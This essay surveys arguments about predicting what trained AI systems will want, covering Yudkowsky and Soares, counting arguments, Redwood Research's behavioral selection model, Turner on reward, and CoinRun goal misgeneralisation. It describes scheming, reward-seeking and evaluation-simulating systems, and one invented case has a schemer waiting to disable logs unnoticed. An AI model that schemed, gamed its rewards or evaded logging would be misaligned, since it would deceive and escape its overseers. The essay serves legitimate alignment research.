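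Soares made the same distinction in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. He said it was very hard to predict what an AI system's equivalent of ice cream would be. His one guess was a sort of lobotomised human puppet that the system would find more engaging than a real person, though he said the truth would probably be stranger. But he thought it was easy to predict that many of the drives an AI system ends up with, and endorses, will have nothing to do with being nice.

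In the same interview, Soares said he expects AI systems to want things related to what developers trained them on, but not exactly those things. This leaves more room for prediction than his book's remark about unpredictability "in principle" might suggest. A forecaster who accepts it can use the training record to narrow down the candidate goals a little, just as someone who knew that our ancestors needed energy could have expected people to want rich food.

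Yudkowsky and Soares are also more confident of some forecasts than of others. On the official site, they only "guess" that today's systems are acquiring odd instincts like the squirrel's. They think it fairly likely that a superintelligence made by gradient descent would pass through a stage with many such instincts and inherit a mess of mistargeted goals from it. They call this just one way things could go wrong, and they are more confident that training will go wrong somehow.

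The forecast about extinction needs a further step, which Soares explained to Spencer Greenberg in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). If AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect, even if the systems aren't hostile.

| Subject of the forecast | Position of Yudkowsky and Soares | Where they state it |
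|---|---|---|
| The particular things a mature system will want | Practically impossible to predict | The book, in Hanson; Soares in Mounk |
| How training leads to those wants | Complicated and perhaps unpredictable in principle, though the wants will be related to the training | The book, in Hanson; Soares in Mounk |
| A stage with many squirrel-like instincts | Fairly likely, but only one possible route | The official site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
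| The general character of the wants | Alien, and almost certainly not aligned with ours | The book, in Hanson and Kraus |
| What the system will do to get what it wants | Acquire resources, computing power and knowledge, and resist interference | Soares in Mounk |
| What will happen to people | Extinction as a side effect | The official site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; Soares in Greenberg |

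Other writers who stress unpredictability make coarse forecasts too. The Scientific American opinion piece *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* calls alignment a buzzword rather than a feasible safety goal. Its title is itself a coarse forecast, since it rules out one way for AI to behave. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024) forecasts that AI systems that could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project will probably pursue unwanted goals, even if developers take significant countermeasures, but it doesn't specify which goals. None of these writers denies outright that people can predict broad properties of an AI system's goals.

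### The argument by premises

The case for a bad outcome with unknown content has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The link between what developers train a system to do and what it ends up wanting is complicated, so nobody can work out its wants in advance.
2. Of all the things a system might want, a future with flourishing people best serves only a few.
3. Nothing in current training methods reliably steers a system toward those few.
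4. A system powerful enough to get its way will therefore probably bring about a future without flourishing people.

To support the claim that few wants favour people, the book tells a story about an alien species that cares whether its homes contain a "correct" number of stones. Hanson quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that most other species would probably not choose a civilisation in which every home contained a large prime number of stones. To the aliens, this preference might seem as natural as kindness does to us. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system to be as indifferent to happy, free people as we are to the number of stones in our houses.

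The comparison works if caring about people is as rare among AI systems as caring about prime numbers of stones is among species. But human evolution never rewarded counting stones, whereas developers constantly reward AI systems for treating people well and train them on an enormous amount of text about human welfare. The third premise is about how often training would produce a value that developers are trying to produce, and the stones example shows only how arbitrary a value can look to an outsider.

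The argument from indifference to extinction also assumes that the system can use the space, energy and materials that people need, and has reason to. The results on instrumental convergence support this assumption best for a system that can take control at little risk. One reader of the book objected that humans are far more intelligent than mushrooms, yet coexist with them peacefully. But people have driven many other species extinct without meaning to, and they have a reason to tolerate fungi because they benefit from healthy soil. A system that could do without people would not have the same reason to tolerate us, though it might have others, such as a slight concern for us.

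### Whether training steers toward good goals

The most obvious evidence that training steers systems toward good goals is that chatbots are mostly helpful. Greenberg pointed out to Soares that developers had become much better at controlling them between GPT-3 and GPT-5. Soares replied that helpful behaviour in training is consistent with a system having either good drives or strange ones. Similarly, early humans would have had more children as they grew cleverer whether they cared about reproduction itself or only about things that led to it.

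The answer depends on how likely each theory makes the helpful behaviour. If we start out thinking the two theories equally likely, and both give a 95% chance of the behaviour we have seen, the evidence changes nothing. But a system with strange drives might misbehave more often, even in training. If the theory that the system has strange drives gave only a 60% chance of the observed behaviour, the probability that the system had good drives would rise from 50% to 95/(95 + 60), or about 61%. These figures are invented, and Soares could reply that training removes any strange drive that affects behaviour visibly, which would push the 60% back up toward 95%.

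Soares also thinks that some failures support the theory of strange drives. Chatbots have encouraged people's delusions, even though the same chatbots, when asked, say they should tell someone in that state to get some sleep. Mounk thinks such cases need not reveal any deep desire. Developers train a chatbot both to please its users and to follow rules, and these aims may conflict, as they do for a welfare officer who wants to help a client but has to follow regulations. On this account, the failure comes from two trained tendencies that people can easily understand, and it gives little support to a forecast of alien goals.

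Vasco Grilo, who reposted Hanson's review, added a passage about dogs by the philosopher Maarten Boudry. Breeders select against aggression, so most dogs are friendly, and Boudry argues that AI is similar because people decide which systems to develop and release. A breeder can predict that a dog will be gentle with children without predicting exactly what it will enjoy chasing. If developers are like breeders, they might be able to predict that an AI system will have a *good* broad property even if they can't predict its particular wants.

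The comparison with dogs is more encouraging than the one with natural selection, but breeders have big advantages over AI developers. They can observe many generations of adult dogs living in ordinary homes, and a dog that turns out badly can't overpower everyone. Kraus says that AI developers, unlike evolution, can pause the process, check how it is going, try clever tests and make changes, and that they work for companies that need useful products and have to obey the law. These advantages help with faults that show up in time, but Soares is mainly worried about faults that don't show up until the system is much more capable.

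### Hanson's objection

Hanson begins his summary of the book with the claim that knowing how a mind evolved or learned "tells you little" about what it will want in other circumstances. In his list of claims to doubt, he writes instead that "one can predict nothing at all" from selection or training, a much stronger claim that Yudkowsky and Soares don't hold. They deny that anyone can reliably predict the details, but Soares expects the wants of AI systems to be related to their training.

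The objection can still hold after this correction. If we can predict broad features of an AI system's goals from its training, developers could presumably choose training that leads to features we like, and the pessimistic conclusion would no longer follow. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need the predictable features to be mostly ones that developers can't control. That position is coherent. A seismologist may know that a fault will produce a large earthquake this century without being able to make it produce a small one instead. But the position depends on developers' methods, so a better method could make it false.

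Hanson also objects that the argument proves far too much. He divides all future creatures that selection or training will have changed into a small "us" and a big "them". We can't predict what they will want, and they will be much more powerful than us, so by the same reasoning they will kill us and we should prevent them from existing. This would apply to our own distant descendants. Some people replied that AI will change faster than our descendants, but Hanson thinks that values also change quickly through culture, and he isn't sure why clock time should matter more than how much the creatures experience. Others replied that human desires are much harder to reshape than those of AI systems. Hanson thinks the difference is smaller, because culture makes people quite pliable.

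A better reply, from a defender of the book, is that good things can survive great changes if beings who value them deliberately make successors who value them too. Random changes to an engine's blueprint will almost certainly stop the engine working, but a skilled engineer can make large changes and keep it working. On this view, the argument is an objection only to unguided change, whether in AI systems or in our descendants. A critic asked whether such skilled changes are easier to make in humans than in AI systems, and noted that the book doesn't discuss them.

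Children differ from AI systems in one way that doesn't depend on anyone's skill. They inherit brains built to nearly the same plan as their parents', with similar sources of pleasure and distress, so many human values have a good chance of reappearing in each generation even if nobody plans it. An AI system has no such inheritance, though its human training data may have part of the same effect. Hanson's comparison is stronger for descendants who differ greatly from us after thousands of generations or extensive genetic engineering, and it isn't obviously absurd to worry about what those descendants will want.

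Hanson also doubts that people must exert all their influence on AI early on. He suggests that people might instead have a long period in which to respond to what AI systems do and reward the behaviour they like. The premise about steering would then have to cover many rounds of correction rather than a single attempt, which would make it harder to defend.

### Whether ignorance can support confidence

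Some critics think it is inconsistent to say that nobody knows what an AI system will want and also be confident that the result will be terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim, however, that training tells us nothing about an AI system's goals. One reader of Hanson's review assumed that they do, and objected that they contradict themselves when they predict from training that AI systems will resist correction. This would be a good objection to someone who did make that claim.

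You can consistently be ignorant of the details and confident of the outcome. Suppose a stranger is about to type a six-digit code into a safe. You don't know which code she will type, but only one of the million possible codes opens the safe, so you can be confident that it will stay shut. Now suppose you learn that she is the owner's sister and that the code is probably a birthday. You still don't know which of the million codes she will type, but you should be much less confident that the safe will stay shut. Your earlier confidence depended on her choice being unrelated to the right code.

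When developers train an AI system, they try to create such a connection between what the system wants and what is good for people. So the inference to a bad outcome is valid only if that effort mostly fails, and Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that it will. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They work at Mechanize, and they say critics accuse the company's work of endangering the world. Kraus raises a similar doubt about Yudkowsky's remark to the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. He considers such confidence premature because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, but he adds that this uncertainty doesn't vindicate the sceptics either.

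The charge of overconfidence is stronger than the charge of inconsistency. Someone who was only 70% sure that training fails to steer a system toward good goals could accept the rest of the argument and still be very worried, but they couldn't call a good outcome vanishingly unlikely, because they would still give training a 30% chance of succeeding.

### How the list of goals changes the answer

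The premise that few possible wants favour people is only about the number of such wants. To conclude that a system probably won't have one of them, a forecaster must also assign probabilities to the possible wants, and different ways of doing so can give very different answers.

Suppose someone lists 1,000 goals that a system might have, and only one of them, wanting people to flourish, is humane. If every goal is equally likely, the humane one has a probability of 0.1%. Now suppose someone else sorts the same goals into four classes, which are wanting to make things, wanting to learn things, wanting approval and wanting people to flourish. The last class contains only the humane goal, so if every class is equally likely, that goal has a probability of 25%. The two forecasters know the same things about the system, but the second gives the humane goal 250 times the probability that the first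 does.

A longer list doesn't remove the problem. There are many ways of wanting people to flourish, since one can care more about their health, their freedom or their company, so the first forecaster might replace the single humane goal with 500 versions of it. The list would then have 1,499 entries, and the humane share would be about 33%. Someone could split the other goals in the same way and lower the share again. The list itself provides no basis for deciding when to stop splitting.

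Training can also favor the humane goal strongly enough to make it likely, even though it is only one of the 1,000 goals on the list. If training makes it 1,000 times as likely as any one of the others, its probability is 1,000/(1,000 + 999), or just over 50%. If training makes it only 100 times as likely, its probability is about 9%.

### Belrose and Pope on counting arguments

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this kind of inference in a 2024 essay for the blog AI Optimists, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticized an argument, discussed in a report by the AI risk researcher Joe Carlsmith, about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can later gain power and pursue its own aims. According to this argument, a system that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, whereas almost any long-term goal could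 give a system a reason to scheme. There would therefore be "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope respond with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. In an experiment they discuss, a neural network was trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers but saw only 992 pairs in training. There are 100 million such pairs, counting numbers that begin with zeros, and 19,999 possible sums. A function that gets the 992 pairs right could give any of these sums for the other 99,999,008, so the number of functions that fit the training data has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions are terrible at addition. If we judged by counting functions, we would expect the network to fail on nearly every new problem, but it learned to add.

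Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that a network can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's team rewarded a network for doing badly on new examples, and obtained networks that were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training still produced a network that scored 98.5%, even though some of the bad networks were close to it, meaning that their internal numbers were similar. Something in the training process favours solutions that work on new examples, and a simple count of functions leaves it out.

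Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. They argue that dice follow the rule only because people design them to. If we applied it to every position in which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to end up standing on a corner, which almost never happens. They conclude that we cannot infer from the number of possible schemers how likely training is to produce one. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

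Such a low figure doesn't follow from the failure of the counting argument, because removing a reason to expect scheming isn't a reason to expect its absence. Belrose and Pope offer some separate evidence against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. But it is hard to say how much this tendency limits a system that can reason at length before it acts.

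They also question whether there is a definite goal to count. On their view, which they call goal reductionism, people ascribe goals to a system to summarise its behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots. As long as the dots are usually flies, either aim feeds the frog equally well, and Belrose and Pope think neither answer has to be the right one. The difference would matter in a tank with black dots painted on the glass, where a frog that aimed at dots could starve while snapping at them. A powerful AI system may similarly meet situations very unlike its training, and Belrose and Pope accept that it is unclear which learned patterns would prevail there.

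### Replies to Belrose and Pope

Carlsmith replied that he had never relied on a strict count. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, which says that there seem to be lots of ways for a system to end up scheming, so scheming deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He compares this to guessing which restaurant Bob went to. Counting may have misled you about how Bob spends his free time, but if you know little about his tastes and the town is full of Chinese restaurants, it still seems reasonable to think he may well have gone to one. Before anyone had tested networks on new examples, Carlsmith would also have given a high probability to their failing. He says that being uncertain often means giving a lot of weight to things that turn out to be false.

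This is a sensible defence of taking scheming seriously, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned", because a guess that could easily be corrected can't justify near-certainty. Belrose was not persuaded even of the weaker conclusion. She replied to a critic that the counting argument fails once we reject the principle of indifference, whether or not we think goals are real.

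Steven Byrnes argued that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the numbers inside the network, because those are what training adjusts. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. In a network with 20 on-off switches, for example, a function that needs eight of them in particular positions leaves 12 free, so 2¹², or 4,096, settings produce it. A function that needs 15 in particular positions leaves five free, so only 32 settings produce it. A setting chosen at random would be 128 times as likely to produce the simpler function. Real addition is much simpler than a function that gives correct answers to 992 problems and arbitrary answers to the rest, so by this count the network should learn to add, and it did.

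Byrnes thinks the same method still leads to pessimism about goals. Suppose ten of the switches have to be in particular positions for the network to plan well, and eight others determine its goal. Those eight have 256 possible settings, and only one gives the network the goal of being helpful. Of the 1,024 settings that make a good planner, only four (about 0.4%) make a helpful one. The other planners would do equally well in training if they were clever enough to see that good behaviour serves their goals for now.

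The imaginary network stores its goal in a separate place, which can hold any goal without affecting how well the network plans. Belrose and Pope deny that training would produce such a design, because keeping the goal separate is inefficient and networks do better when they specialise. The calculation also assumes that the network schemes whatever its goal is. Byrnes would agree that counting gives negligible evidence of doom if there were other reasons to think scheming unrealistic, and he isn't sure that counting is a good way to think about today's language models.

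Another participant in the discussion asked what counting possible goals adds once we weight them by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6, even though nearly every number between 0 and 1 is a wrong guess about its bias. The reply was that we can weight each possibility by its probability when we count, and that on every reasonable weighting most of the probability still falls on goals that people don't want. The sceptic then asked why the same argument wouldn't rule out image recognition, speech synthesis and chatbots that follow instructions in languages their developers didn't use when training them to follow instructions.

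These successes are good evidence about skills that people can check. Training penalizes a network that misreads photographs, but it may not penalize a planner that hides an unwanted goal. So the success of deep learning weakens the general claim that training never produces what developers want, but it is much weaker evidence about systems that can hide their goals. The dispute depends on how likely training is to produce such systems.

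### What could justify one way of spreading probability

Calling the possibilities equally likely justifies neither the 0.1% nor the 25% in the example. A forecaster could justify one figure over the other with evidence about which solutions training favours. For instance, researchers could train many networks on data that fit several goals and record how often each goal results. The frequencies would not depend on how anyone had listed the goals, though they might change for much larger systems or different training methods.

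One reader of the book suggested an argument for pessimism that doesn't rely on counting. The reader argued that in modern training, many different goals rarely fit the data equally well. The usual problem, on this view, is that the data contain tiny regularities nobody knows about, so the goal that scores best isn't the one developers had in mind. For example, a system with something like human empathy might spend an extra 0.03% of its computation worrying about whether its overseers approve of it. Over ten million calculus problems, it might lose out to a stranger system that thinks only about calculus.

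The reader's real example was flattery, which became common because people rating chatbots favoured agreeable answers over sincere ones more than most engineers had expected. If this is how unwanted goals arise, they are unpredictable mainly because developers don't know their data well enough. Developers could then learn something about a system's likely motives by finding out which behaviour its training actually rewards.

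## Predicting the kind of motive from the training process

Several motives can lead to the same behaviour, so knowing which behaviour a system's training rewards does not show why the system behaves that way. An intermediate prediction is about the kind of motive the system has, such as wanting to help users or only wanting their approval, and it usually starts from the training process.

### Why the same rewards fit different motives

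Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI system that learns to say whether computer code is correct. A human engineer checks each answer, and the system gets a reward when the engineer agrees with it. The system could learn to report what it believes about the code, or to say whatever the engineer would conclude. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training and the system is capable enough to judge the code correctly, both ways of answering earn the full reward. But when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, an honest system reports the bug, while the other kind, which Friedl and colleagues call an "evaluation simulator", approves the code.

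They call training ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviour is best for both in every situation that training covers. They then prove that if training doesn't favour any of several equally capable systems, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. So if the evaluator would make mistakes in situations outside training, rewarding behaviour can't guarantee an honest system, even if every reward during training is correct.

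Mistakes during training make the problem worse if the system can learn to predict them. Suppose the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, which appears in 20 of 1,000 examples. A system that reports these bugs earns 980 rewards, and one that imitates the engineer earns 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that in such cases every system that earns the most reward possible is an evaluation simulator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment with a similar result, in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct but no better at finding correct answers.

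The theorem about perfect feedback shows what training could produce, but not how likely each outcome is. It also assumes that training does not favor any one of several equally capable systems, which is unlikely to be exactly true because networks learn some solutions more easily than others. A forecaster therefore needs to know which motives would earn a high reward and which of those a network is likely to acquire.

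### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to use possibly misaligned AI systems safely, proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025. It treats a trained system as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning anything inside the system that helps determine its actions, from a habit of agreeing with users to a long-term plan.

When a pattern leads to an action that earns a high reward, training tends to strengthen the pattern, which then drives more of the system's behaviour. A pattern's actions thus affect its own later influence. The model predicts that the patterns controlling a released system will tend to be those whose actions during training did the most to keep them in control.

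In a simplified model of training, two patterns each initially control half of a system's answers, and their answers earn average rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. Each round, we multiply each pattern's share by its average reward and then rescale the shares to add up to 100%. The more successful pattern controls 60% of the answers after one round and 98% after ten. If both patterns earned 0.9, each would keep its half. Gradient descent does not work with shares, but it too does little to favor one of two patterns that earn the same reward.

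Mallen and Shlegeris represent the process as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post by one of the model's creators, explains that each point in the graph is a possible consequence of a pattern's actions. For a system that writes code, part of the graph might look like this:

code passes its tests → system earns a high reward → training strengthens the pattern → pattern influences the released system → system gains long-term power

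A motive is fit if acting on it during training leads to influence over the released system. We classify a fit motive by where its target appears in the graph.

Fitness-seekers want influence over the released system for its own sake, or want something just before it in the graph, such as reward. Schemers want something after it, such as the long-term power they need for their own aims. The third class is mixtures of context-dependent drives, which the post calls "kludges". These drives aim at things early in the graph, such as passing a particular kind of test or pleasing a user. One drive alone would not earn a high reward in every situation, but a large enough collection, tuned to the situations in training, could do as well as a single goal. The squirrel's urge to hoard nuts is one such drive.

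In their ideal forms, all three classes behave the same way during training, and all cheat on a faulty test whenever that earns more reward. A developer who catches a system cheating learns that training rewarded cheating, but not which class the system belongs to.

### Varieties of fitness-seeker

Reward is only one thing a fitness-seeker might want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) also describes systems that want each action to be reinforced as strongly as possible, and systems that want to be the ones doing the work after release.

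In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm reinforces an action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task, so every action has the same return as the whole task. A system that cares only about the return on its current action would then behave like one that cares about its reward for the task. If developers also score each step separately, the two can behave differently. This difference could matter for safety because it would be nearly impossible for a system to take over the world in one action, though the system might still cooperate with its own later actions.

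An influence-seeker wants to stay in use and may give up reward to do so. Unlike a reward-seeker, it would not cheat for an extra point today if cheating would get it replaced tomorrow. Redwood Research concludes that developers who keep retraining every system they catch chasing reward may end up with an influence-seeker or a schemer, since those motives survive the retraining. The risk is greatest if developers train directly against their own warning signs.

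### One password and three motives

A small invented case shows how the classes come apart. A company trains a system on 10,000 short programming tasks and rewards it when its code passes the tests. We can compare three motives that the system might have acquired:

- It wants the highest possible score on its current task.
- It wants to control as much computing hardware as possible in twenty years, and it does its tasks well so that the company will release it.
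- It has a collection of drives, such as wanting to see tests pass, keep code tidy and hear reviewers thank it.

Each motive leads to the same code on all 10,000 tasks, so each earns the same reward. After release, in a situation unlike any in training, the system finds an administrator's password that would let it change its own scores or switch off the logs that record what it does.

The fitness-seeker changes its score. The schemer leaves the score alone because a suspicious score would attract attention, and checks whether it can switch off the logs unnoticed. If it can't, it keeps working and waits. The mixture probably keeps working too, since it can pass its tests without the password and none of its drives gives it another use for it. A system with the goal the company intended would report the password, but a schemer might also report it to gain the company's trust.

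The forecast for the fitness-seeker is less certain than it sounds, because a released system may no longer receive scores. Redwood Research considers it unclear what a reward-seeker would do then. It might always act on the possibility that it is still in training, however unlikely that seems. Or its desire for reward might fade as it became more confident that training was over, giving any other motives more influence. Its behaviour could then improve if those motives included even slight decency, or become much worse if they included slight ambition.

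The classes also differ in how they would use greater abilities. A capable reward-seeker has reason to look for ways to get reward that nobody has tried. Whether it would try to take power from people depends partly on how long it expects its current task to last, since a system that expects its score within an hour has little time for a takeover. According to the post on the model's role, mixtures are unlikely to carry out highly unprecedented strategies competently, because their drives fit the situations in which they developed. Soares and Yudkowsky would probably be less reassured, since they expect a superintelligence with many odd drives to invent new ways to satisfy those drives.

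### What selection leaves open

When several motives would earn the same reward in training, other factors make a network more likely to acquire one than another. Redwood Research calls these factors "implicit priors".

One such influence is how widely a motive applies. "Get a high reward" gives a system guidance on every task, so training may reinforce it far more often than a drive that matters only in some tasks. This favours fitness-seekers and schemers over mixtures. Schemers, however, want reward only as a means to a long-term goal, so they also have to check whether it still serves that goal and stop seeking it if it doesn't. In training, this check always gives the same answer, so it never changes what the system does. Redwood Research suggests that this extra reasoning might fade, leaving a system that seeks reward or influence for its own sake.

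This argument is reasonable if the check has its own machinery, which training could let decay. But a system that already plans ahead for many other purposes might apply the same planning to its own future with almost no extra work, leaving little to decay. Redwood Research also notes that an influence-seeker's readiness to seek influence by means other than scoring well might decay in the same way. It doesn't assume that any of these bad motives will dominate, since some training methods may let the intended motives fit nearly as well.

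The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze, and then trained most of them again on a second object. They tested what each agent did when a maze contained two objects, usually a pair it had never encountered together. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When they scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

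Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did, which fits a known bias in this kind of network. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object shifts the values of its features until the object's total reaches a fixed level.

In a simple version, all values start at 0, the fixed level is 1, and each shift affects colour and shape equally. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 0.5 each. A black cross then already has a value of 0.5, so training on it adds only another 0.5, which raises "cross" to 0.75 and "black" to 0.25. The agent now prefers a red ring to a black one, even though its most recent training was on a black object. An agent trained on the same two crosses in the opposite order would also learn to reach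 both, but it would prefer the black ring.

A version of the model that ignored order predicted the real agents' preferences almost as well, so Brown and Young conclude that order explains a relatively small share of the variation. They tested only one type of network in one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. But a version of the model fitted only to agents with one stage of training still predicted the preferences of agents with two. This supports the idea that a training history can predict motives, at least when the possible motives are as simple as liking red things.

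A language model's training history is much longer, and according to the persona selection model, its character traces back to the first stage. If early motives persist as they did in the mazes, two systems with identical final training could have different motives, and a forecaster who looked only at the last stage would miss the difference.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not what a trained system tries to get. In his view, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it, but does not automatically create a desire for reward. His argument predates the behavioral selection model, but it bears directly on which of that model's classes to expect.

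In one of his examples, a person trains an AI system by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. At those moments, the system is probably processing information about trash and bins, so training strengthens the parts of the network used to recognise trash and pick it up. Suppose the system later discovers that the button affects its training. It could press the button itself, but training has not reinforced a desire to do so. If it cares about putting trash away, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so could change that goal.

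Turner also answered the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. If a system gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Turner used this ambiguity, which Friedl and colleagues later formalised, to argue that reward-seekers have no special advantage. He expected capable systems to have at most a fairly weak desire for reward alongside stronger desires for other things, which would put them closer to mixtures than to fitness-seekers.

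One critic replied that the argument proves less than it seems to, even for the algorithms Turner discussed. Training might produce a network that contains its own learning process, and that inner process might aim at reward even though the outer algorithm only strengthens what came before the reward. Turner's description of the algorithm could therefore be correct without establishing the resulting system's goals.

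In 2025 Turner withdrew part of his argument. He had assumed that a system would have no concept of reward early in training, so there would be no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But a language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. It may also learn the stereotype that clever AI systems seek reward, and apply it to itself. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

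His prediction is unusually easy to check for a forecast about motives, because he said what would prove him wrong. Researchers would have to find a system that, in over 70% of cases across varied tasks, chooses more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward. The system would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself, and it must not have been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so.

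When a language model writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, people often call this "reward hacking". In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner calls it "specification gaming", because the system has found an unintended way to satisfy the task's stated requirements and may not be aiming at the reward signal at all. One commenter was unsure how to apply this distinction and suspected that it was not very natural. Another suggested drawing the causal chain and asking which point on it the system is aiming at.

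That suggestion makes much of the disagreement a matter of degree. Redwood Research counts a system as a reward-seeker if it has a goal extremely close to reward, such as performing well by the standards of its training. Such a system might fail Turner's test because it never touches the reward signal. But the two positions still lead to different predictions. If Turner is right, many systems will have motives that formed around the tasks themselves and that depend on what the network already tended to think about when each reward arrived.

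### What evidence would narrow the forecast

In 2026 a group of researchers proposed a science of model intentions to distinguish between motives that can produce the same behaviour. They separate a system's behaviour from its intention (what it is trying to do on a particular occasion) and from the more lasting structure of drives, values and priorities behind both, including which drive prevails when two conflict. A system might be helpful because it cares about users or because it has noticed signs that somebody is watching, and these motives would lead to different behaviour if the signs disappeared.

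They argue that researchers need two other kinds of data besides ordinary samples of behaviour. Researchers can study what happens inside the network, where similar behaviour may have different causes. They can also create situations in which the candidate motives would lead to different actions, such as the one with the password.

The password case can show why both would help. Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability of 50% for the mixture, 40% for the fitness-seeker and 10% for the schemer. The training record doesn't change these figures, because it is equally likely under all three motives. The forecaster gives the fitness-seeker a 20% chance of leaving its score alone, and each of the others a 95% chance. If the system leaves its score alone, the probabilities become about 73% for the mixture, 12% for the fitness-seeker and 15% for the schemer. The fitness-seeker is now much less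 likely, but the mixture is still five times as likely as the schemer, because the forecaster expected the same behavior from both.

Now suppose researchers can test the network's internals for plans to avoid the logs. The test finds such plans in 60% of schemers and gives a false alarm for 2% of other systems. A positive result would raise the probability that the system is a schemer from 15% to about 84%. These figures are invented, and the error rates for a real system would be hard to establish without examples whose motives researchers already knew.

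One project in the proposal is "inverse constitution learning". Developers sometimes write a constitution, a document that states which values a system should follow and which take priority. The project would instead infer a system's actual priorities from its behaviour, explanations and internal states. Recovering even one level of these priorities would be useful if it predicted, for instance, when a system's wish to help gives way to its wish to avoid harm. A developer who trained a system on a written constitution would still need to do this, since different motives could fit that training equally well.

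The proposal notes that some bad behaviour reveals no lasting motive, as when a meaningless string of characters makes a system ignore its rules. Researchers would have to separate such cases from the rest. It also notes that motives may be hard to describe in ordinary language. Someone could list an author's favourite words and sentence patterns without capturing the style, and a system's particular kind of flattery might similarly depend on how several tendencies interact. One reader warned that a map of a system's motives could easily become too messy to use, and preferred to investigate the motive behind one piece of misconduct at a time.

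### Motives that change after training

The behavioral selection model assumes that an AI system's motives come from what training selected. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that the model leaves out the system's reflection. This is the most serious objection to using the model for long-range forecasts. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* accepts the objection and allows that reflection and deliberation might be the main cause of an AI system's motives.

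Natural selection helps explain why people want status or children, but many of their other aims come from culture. According to the post, something similar should happen to AI systems once they can remain coherent for long enough, share memories with each other and influence their own learning. At present they tend to lose coherence over very long tasks. If the comparison is right, the motives that training selected would be only a starting point, and systems with the same training could develop different aims after working in different places.

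Redwood Research gives two reasons to expect the motives of fitness-seekers in particular to change. First, a system that wants only a high reward on its current task has little reason to make sure it will want the same thing next week. If it also has a weak long-term goal, that goal gives it a reason to shape its future motives, and may gradually become its main one. Second, it is unclear what wanting "reward" means in unfamiliar circumstances. A system that gained full control of the process that rewards it would have to decide what, if anything, still counted as earning a reward, because its training would not have determined this.

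This makes the model more useful for systems that work under supervision on tasks like those in their training than for a superintelligence that has had years to reconsider its aims. The post similarly describes the model as quite predictive, especially in the short to medium term.

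## How predictions of goals have fared in experiments

An experiment tests a forecast of a system's goals only if somebody made the forecast before seeing the result. In many studies, researchers found an unexpected goal or trait and explained it afterwards. The explanation may well be right, but nobody has yet used it to predict a result. Other experiments fall between these two cases, because researchers designed them to bring out a particular wrong goal that they suspected a system might learn.

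### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues used it for one of the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on computer-generated levels, rewarding it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

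At least three goals were consistent with the agent's training: reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right. The agent's behavior when the coin was moved counted against the first. To distinguish between the other two, the team made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

However, the agent's two parts had learned different things. The actor, which chooses the moves, behaved as if its goal were to go right. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to improve the actor. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was touching the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference.

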